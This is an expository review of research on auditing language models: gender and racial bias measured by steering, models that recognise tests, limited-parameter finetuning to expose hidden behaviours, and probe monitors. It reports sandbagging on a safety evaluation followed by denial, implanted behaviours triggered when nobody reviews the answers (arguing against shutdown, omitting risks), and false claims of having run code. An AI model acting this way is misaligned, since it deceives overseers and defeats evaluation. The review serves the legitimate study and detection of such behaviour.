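To test a model for gender bias, auditors usually change the gender in a prompt and compare the answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead leave gender out of the prompt and change how strongly the model's activations represent it. They find a direction v along which activations differ between masculine and feminine language. They then remove whatever the current activations contain along that direction, relative to a neutral point, and add a chosen amount λ of it:

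h′ = (neutral version of h) + λv

Suppose the activations are (3, 2) and the gender direction v is (1, 0), with a neutral value of 0. The method first changes the activations to (0, 2), then to (1, 2) for λ = 1 or (−1, 2) for λ = −1. The rest of the network runs as usual. If the probability of rating a loan applicant as a bad risk rises steadily from 30% to 40% as λ goes from −1 to 1, the model's sensitivity is 5 percentage points per unit of λ.

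In a test with 1,000 loan applicants, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of men and women differed by less than one percentage point. Steering the model's internal representations of gender gave a sensitivity of about 5 points, with masculine representations leading to more ratings of bad credit. These figures aren't on the same scale, because one unit of steering strength (λ) needn't correspond to changing one word. They still suggest that the model's decision depends on something connected with gender that changing the wording didn't affect.

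The researchers also asked models whether to convict a defendant, with one statement by the defendant as the only evidence. The table shows differences in conviction rates for the two output tests and sensitivities for the two steering tests. Positive numbers mean more convictions for black defendants.

| Model | Statement in a black or white dialect | Race stated in the prompt | Steering, from dialect data | Steering, from racial identity data |
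|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B, trained on legal texts | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The results of the two output tests differed, sharply for some models. All four models convicted fewer defendants when the prompt stated that the defendant was black, perhaps because earlier training had made the models cautious about explicit mentions of race. The two steering tests gave results in the same direction, but for Saul-7B one result was more than four times the other. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the two steering vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

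Agreement between two steering vectors doesn't prove that either measures how the model would treat real people, because steering might produce activations that no real statement would cause. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues tested prompts with strong indirect signs of gender, and the measured bias rose towards the steering estimates. This is good evidence that the bias is real. It also means that a better output test could have found the bias, as happened with Clever Hans, although here the internal test gave the auditors a reason to look for it.

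### Models that recognise a test

Auditors can improve a badly chosen prompt, but better prompts may not help if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, an auditor should expect to see the behaviour twice, compared with 20 times if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognises all of them, the auditor won't see the behaviour at all.

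Behaviour of this kind also occurs in models that researchers didn't train to show it. Cywiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, output-only access wasn't enough to identify models that hid their abilities. Lamerton and Roger found that output-only audits also usually miss a hidden loyalty that a model shows only in narrow circumstances.

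Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measured how well a model with a hidden behaviour can pass for a harmless one. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One omitted obvious risks from its advice, for example, and another argued against being shut down. Five control models saw the same prompts in training but always behaved well. The researchers tried ten techniques for exposing hidden behaviour, including prefilling, and collected 100 answers per technique from each model. In these 10,000 answers, the models with a hidden behaviour revealed it no more often than the controls appeared to show it.

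An auditor who happened to write that nobody was checking would easily have seen the misbehaviour. But auditors have to think of the right cue, and a model that recognises tests without such an explicit statement could rely on cues that no auditor has noticed. Access to internals might help, because auditors could try to change the model's representation of being tested. Tim Hua and colleagues studied whether steering can make models that recognise evaluations act as they would in deployment.

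### Training a random part of the model

Kane and colleagues propose a different solution that doesn't require the auditor to know the cue. The auditor trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that has never had it. To measure this, they divide the score after limited training by the score after training all the trainable weights. If a model scores 60 with 5% of the weights and 80 with all of them, it has recovered 60/80, or 75%, of the behaviour.

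When only 5% of the weights could change, each of the five Qwen3-8B models showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did. The fraction matters because a model learns nothing if too few weights can change, while changing too many lets any model learn the behaviour. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly. The training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. For example, those for the model that opposed AI regulation included answers that dismissed internal safety checks.

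Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but other researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that caused this. That search found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights in an adapter, the model recovered 64% of the false claims about code and none of the other two behaviours. Gemma3-27b-it, which can express distress in long conversations, also needed fewer trained weights to learn to do so than models without this tendency.

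This method changes the model's weights, so it isn't output-only, although a company could let auditors make the changes through an interface without showing them the weights. It doesn't draw on the model's architecture either, because the weights to change are chosen at random, without regard to layer or attention head, and the auditor judges the result from the model's answers. Its main limitation is that the auditor has to suspect a behaviour to supply examples of it, whereas AuditBench's auditor has to discover an unknown one. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

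### How much of the architecture these tools use

Most of the internal tools in these studies also use little information about the architecture. A sparse autoencoder can take a vector from almost any network, and steering adds a vector to the activations at some layer. The logit lens depends slightly more on the architecture, because it works only if intermediate layers represent predictions in roughly the same way as the last one. None of these tools follows a signal from one attention head to another, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, or separates what a head attends to from what it copies. Their mixed results are therefore evidence about methods that read or change activations, but provide little evidence about whether auditors would benefit from analysis that uses the architecture.

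Architecture could still affect whether such tools work. Carmichael (2026) tested this in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. The probes were meant to find tokens that a model predicts badly despite seeming confident.

The probe's scores correlate with the model's errors, but much of what the probe detected was the model's confidence, which anyone can read from the output probabilities. In GPT-2 small, the scores' correlation with the loss on each token was 0.514, where 1 would mean that they ranked the tokens identically. After Carmichael controlled for confidence and for the length of the activation vector, the correlation fell to 0.289. Also controlling for how widely GPT-2 small spread its probabilities reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3% of the original correlation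 on average. In a separate test, part of the remaining correlation survived after controlling for predictions that a small network made from the final layer, so the earlier layers seem to contain some additional information.

The probe's extra information had little practical value in Carmichael's test. One monitor flagged the 20% of tokens about which GPT-2 small was least confident, and another flagged the 20% that the probe rated worst. A token counted as an error if its loss was above the median. The errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. But flagging 20% of tokens at random would catch a fifth of the errors that the confidence monitor missed, which Carmichael calculates as 13.0% of all errors. The probe's advantage over random flagging was therefore 1.9 percentage points, or 2.7 points when each monitor flagged only 10% of tokens.

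Carmichael also reports that, at a 20% flag rate, between 10.9% and 13.4% of errors in most question-answering tests were caught only by the probes. Those tasks have no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the probes rather than chance. The probes performed close to chance on plausible-sounding false answers.

The evidence about architecture comes mainly from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with similar methods. After controlling for confidence, the correlation was about 0.10 in the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. None of those six has either 24 layers or 16 heads per layer, so we can't tell whether the number of layers, the number of heads, or the combination matters. Learning rate and batch size also varied with model size.

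Training also matters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 24 layers and 16 heads, the correlation fell from 0.297 early in training to 0.106 later, while the model got better at predicting text. Its architecture could therefore support the signal, but training didn't preserve it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. This difference is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, although Carmichael argues only that the architecture determines the outcome within one training recipe. Carmichael acknowledges that testing even that claim would require models that differ only in the number of layers or only in the number of heads.
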